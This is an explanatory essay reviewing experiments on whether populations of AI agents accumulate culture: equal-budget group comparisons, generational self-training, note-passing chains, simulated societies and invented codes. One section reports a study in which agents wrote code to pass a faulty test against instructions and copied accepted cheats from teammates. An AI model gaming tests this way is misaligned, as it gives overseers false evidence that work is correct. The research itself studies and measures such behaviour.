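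This research is also hard to use against the idea of a single dominant AI, because a model that can hold the necessary debate with itself may not need other minds. Evans and colleagues write that reasoning is social even when it happens inside one mind, but by that definition a genius working entirely alone counts as a society. Their claim then doesn't rule out one system pulling ahead of everyone else.

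Their practical proposal, which does not depend on the definition, is for institutions in which AI systems and people check one another, much as courts and legislatures do. This would be useful if power were spread among many systems with different aims, but it would offer less protection if most of the agents were copies of one model, because copies would provide little independent judgment of one another.

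## Can AI systems build a cumulative culture of their own?

If Evans and colleagues are right that the next leap in intelligence will be social, AI agents should be able to achieve more as a population than separately. A convincing test must show that later agents start from what earlier agents found, and that they reach results one agent would not have reached with the same amount of computing. The second requirement resembles the product definition of cumulative culture.

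### Why the budgets must be equal

A group of agents uses more computation than one agent, and this helps even if they never communicate. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly. If five copies answer separately and make independent mistakes, the majority is right 68% of the time, and at least one copy is right 99% of the time. If five copies discussed the question and then scored 68%, the discussion would have been no more accurate than a majority vote without it.

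*Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compares each group with separate copies of the same model that together write as much text as the group. The group has to beat one copy, then the copies' majority vote, and finally the chance that at least one copy is right. A group that passes the last test has found correct answers that none of the separate copies gave.

When every agent could see the whole question, none of three established ways of organising a group beat the vote on any of six tests. The researchers then gave four agents different evidence, while the facts all four shared pointed to a wrong answer. Agents that discussed their conclusions for two rounds were right 69% of the time, no better than the 70% chance that at least one separate copy was right. Agents that simply passed on their facts were right 96% of the time, compared with 65% for separate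 copies on the same budget.

However, a single agent with all the facts and an equal budget scored 94%, so the group had mostly just recombined facts that the experimenters had divided among its members. Groups have a more natural advantage when there is too much material for one agent to read. In one such test, a team of three agents that divided up the documents and a fourth that combined their findings scored 93%. Agents left to organise themselves opened many of the same documents and scored 20%.

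*At Equal Inference Cost* (2026) applied the equal-budget test to improvement over time by letting a single agent and a team evolve on simulated household tasks. With the same number of calls to the model, the team's success rate was 1.5 percentage points higher, a difference that could easily be chance. Even with two to three times as much computing, the team tied with the single agent.

### Groups that train on their own work

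He and colleagues also looked for improvement over generations. Four copies of a small model worked on a task, an automatic check picked out the good results, and the researchers trained the next generation on them. A new generation replaced the old one only if it did better on fresh problems.

| Task | Generations of training | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning how to rearrange stacked blocks | 4 | 61% | 95% |
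| Pooling facts held by different agents | 5 | 51% | 89% |
| Hanabi, a cooperative card game | 6 | 0 out of 25 | 4.5 out of 25 |

The Hanabi result is the clearest sign of a ratchet. When training continued on games played by one fixed generation, the score stopped rising at about 2.9. It reached 4.5 only when each generation learned from the one before.

The group itself contributed less to the improvement in block-stacking. A single agent's first draft also improved, from 37% to 67%, and by the end the group only picked a valid plan whenever one of its members had found one. Part of the gain may just reflect shorter thinking, since the first generation ran out of space in 60% of its attempts and the last in about a quarter.

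In *The Ratchet Effect in Silico*, Zhuang (2025) had four different small models each propose solutions to mathematical problems. A solution entered a shared memory only if all the other models judged it correct. The models then trained on the solutions they rated most highly. Their average scores on four tests of mathematics and science rose by 9 to 19 points, 3 to 6.5 points more than with the best method that involved no interaction.

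Training on one another's work helped the models only when they checked it. Their average rose from about 41% before training to 55% afterwards with the checks, but fell to 38% without them. Zhuang's comparison with isolated learning is less conclusive, because four models that check everything probably use more computing than one model learning alone.

### What a note leaves out

Training changes the models themselves, but agents at work often pass on what they have learned in short written summaries. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) measured how much is lost this way, using 56 small simulated worlds with hidden rules. In one, the agent had to work out that lamps showed how to set two dials, and then press two buttons in the right order. An agent that knew nothing about the rules almost always failed, while one that had read a 300-character statement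 of them usually succeeded.

In one condition, a single agent played each world eight times and remembered everything. In the other, eight agents played once each and left a note of up to 300 characters for the next. The chains improved from agent to agent, as cumulative culture requires, but they learned more slowly than the single agent did with the same number of attempts. For four of the six models tested, the eighth agent in the chain did about as well as the single agent had on its fourth attempt.

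Liu located the loss by changing one thing at a time. These are the scores of one OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, on the ten worlds where its chains lost the most:

| What each new agent received | Average score out of 5, attempts 5 to 8 |
|---|---|
| A note based on the previous note and one attempt | 1.65 |
| A note of the same length, by a writer who had read the record of every attempt | 3.47 |
| The full record of every attempt | 4.29 |
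| Nothing, because the same agent kept playing | 4.24 |

Most of the loss came from summarising summaries. The length limit explains only part of it, and replacing the agent did no harm. An agent that sees a lamp blink once may leave it out of its note, so the next agent can't compare that blink with the one it sees. Across all the worlds, a correct fact in one of this model's notes survived into the next 89% of the time, but a fact missing from one note appeared in the next only 14% of the time.

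People may be better at this. Tessler and colleagues found in 2021 that chains of people who left messages about unfamiliar video games learned about as fast as individuals with unlimited attempts. The comparison with Liu's agents is loose, because they met a new layout each time and so could not pass on a route.

### Rules and texts in a simulated world

None of these experiments let agents decide what to work on. In *TerraLingua* (2026), agents lived on a grid where they had to find food, could have offspring and died after at most 100 time steps. They could also leave texts for others to read, edit or destroy. Each run began with 20 agents and lasted up to 3,000 steps, and the researchers ran each version of the world five times.

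| Version of the world | Average survival of the population (steps) | Texts per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version, with scarce food and a little guidance | 1,671 | 5.3 |
| No guidance beyond the physical rules | 1,590 | 2.3 |
| Encouragement to be creative | 108 | 9.6 |
| Longer memory | 755 | 2.8 |
| Longer memory and plentiful food | 419 | 3.7 |
| Agents could not read existing texts | 2,251 | 3.3 |

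Agents told to be creative wrote a lot, neglected to eat and soon died out. In the basic version, agents began with greetings and notes about food, and went on to write plans for sharing energy and a guide they edited together. One population wrote orders to report to a command centre, and later manifestos for independence. Agents that could not read earlier texts shared less and fought more.

*TerraLingua* concludes that cumulative development does not follow from "scale, intelligence, or creativity alone". The evidence on creativity is good, but the experiment did not really test intelligence or scale, because every agent ran on the same model and every run started with 20 agents.

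It is also unclear whether the culture made anyone better off, since the populations that could not read their predecessors' texts survived longest. The longest chain of texts that built on one another averaged 175 texts in the basic version and 102 with plentiful food, but the basic populations lasted four times as long, so their chains grew more slowly. The AI model that judged which texts built on which rated only about 0.4% of the texts in the basic version as at least moderately novel.

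### A language that weaker models could learn

*GLOSSOGEN* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) studied whether agents can invent a language and pass it on. One agent could see and treat a sick alien, and another had the treatment instructions. In the harder version, they had only 150 characters per patient for their messages. Between patients, some pairs could talk without limit about what had gone wrong.

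Pairs of strong models that had both a tight limit and time for discussion developed compact codes. One pair used "@L12gA" for an instruction to sound a gentle tone near all six faces for 12 seconds, starting from the left. The models could often understand new combinations of familiar parts, so the codes were more than memorised abbreviations.

Two weaker models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B, invented no such codes. They may have struggled with the task itself, since even with 2,000 characters they saved only 31% of patients, while the strong models saved 92%. But when Llama replaced one member of a pair that already had a code, it partly learned it from past messages. Its success rate rose by about one percentage point for each earlier round it had seen, though it stayed far below that of stronger newcomers.

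Chimpanzees similarly learned to use the peanut box only from a trained companion. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues argue that current models have the ingredients of cumulative culture. "Ingredients" is a fair description because no later generation in the experiment improved a code.

### Copying what pays

Agents that copy successful peers can also spread behaviour that harms the group. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three AI models write strategies for games in which individual and group interests conflict. The researchers then simulated 512 users who each chose a model and told it to be either selfish or cooperative. Over 2,000 generations, users tended to copy the choices of others who had earned more.

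One of the games resembled the canal example, except that contributions doubled in value instead of tripling. Players got back half of what they contributed in a group of four, but only about 3% in a group of 64. The table shows how the simulations ended, where 0% is the group's worst possible total and 100% is its best.

| Game | Result in groups of 4 | Result in groups of 64 | Cooperative users, groups of 4 | Cooperative users, groups of 64 |
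|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributing to a shared fund | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Preventing a disaster | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Harvesting a shared resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Small groups probably did better because some of them happened to contain only cooperative users, who earned a lot and attracted imitators. Payoff-biased copying can improve a bow because a better bow helps its owner without harming the neighbours. In this game, the choices that earned one user more reduced total earnings. The players were anonymous and could not talk or punish anyone, so the results show what happens without institutions and leave open whether AI agents could build or follow them.

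Agents also copy cheating. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which a correct program would fail. Agents could report the fault, but the instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

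Rejecting cheats helped only partly, since 34% of the agents that saw one still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly all of them. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, let each agent see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings.

Most of these figures come from one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Other OpenAI models and two open models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never did, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Little of the habit carried over through notes. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was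 39%. The summaries that lose useful discoveries may therefore also lose some bad habits.

### Copying, variation, notes and selection

Exact copying of trained models should help AI systems accumulate knowledge, but text that agents rewrite is less reliable. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) found in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* that as models retell a text, small changes add up and the text drifts towards certain typical forms. Because agents can take in large bodies of information at once, as Anthropic points out, a newcomer can counter this drift in a way people cannot, by reading a record of everything its predecessors did and saw. Liu's results suggest that keeping such records helps more than giving agents better instructions for writing notes.

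Low variation is a bigger obstacle, as Henrich feared. In Zhuang's experiment, mixed groups improved faster and further than groups of similar models. People who rely on AI could also become less varied in their ideas. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) argues that generative models overproduce common phrases and ideas, and that this could slow human cumulative culture.

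Notes are also a poor substitute for a teacher, since a reader cannot ask for an explanation. Newcomers in the alien experiment often asked their partners about unfamiliar codes by sending messages such as "P7?".

Human developers decide what enters the next training run. They can stop errors and cheating from becoming permanent, but only if they select for the right thing. In the Hanabi experiment by He and colleagues, the filter at first removed every uncertain move from the training data, and the next agents lost fewer lives only because they played fewer cards.

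### The group or the model?

Improvement over generations can come from the model's tendencies, even if the agents learn nothing from one another. In a 2024 experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes, ten generations of agents played a game about giving to others. After each generation, the more successful half survived and advised the newcomers. Generosity rose among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those running on GPT-4o. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) notes that each model may simply have drifted towards the strategies it favours. To rule this out, researchers need a comparison group in which success does not affect who survives.

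The agents in *TerraLingua* had also almost certainly been trained on text about constitutions and manifestos, so writing one was hardly an invention. The experiments are better evidence that agents can reuse and extend what they know than that they could start a culture from nothing.

These experiments also ran for only four to six generations, too few to show whether a culture is open-ended, and He and colleagues' gains were already shrinking. In block-stacking, the first generation of training improved accuracy on fresh problems by 29.5 percentage points and the fourth by 2.1. Few unsolved problems remained, so the slowdown may be due more to the test than to the agents. He and colleagues conclude that a group needs a steady supply of new problems that it can solve only some of the time. Zhuang's system already generated its own mathematical problems and adjusted their difficulty, but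 this is harder in fields where nobody can quickly check the answers.
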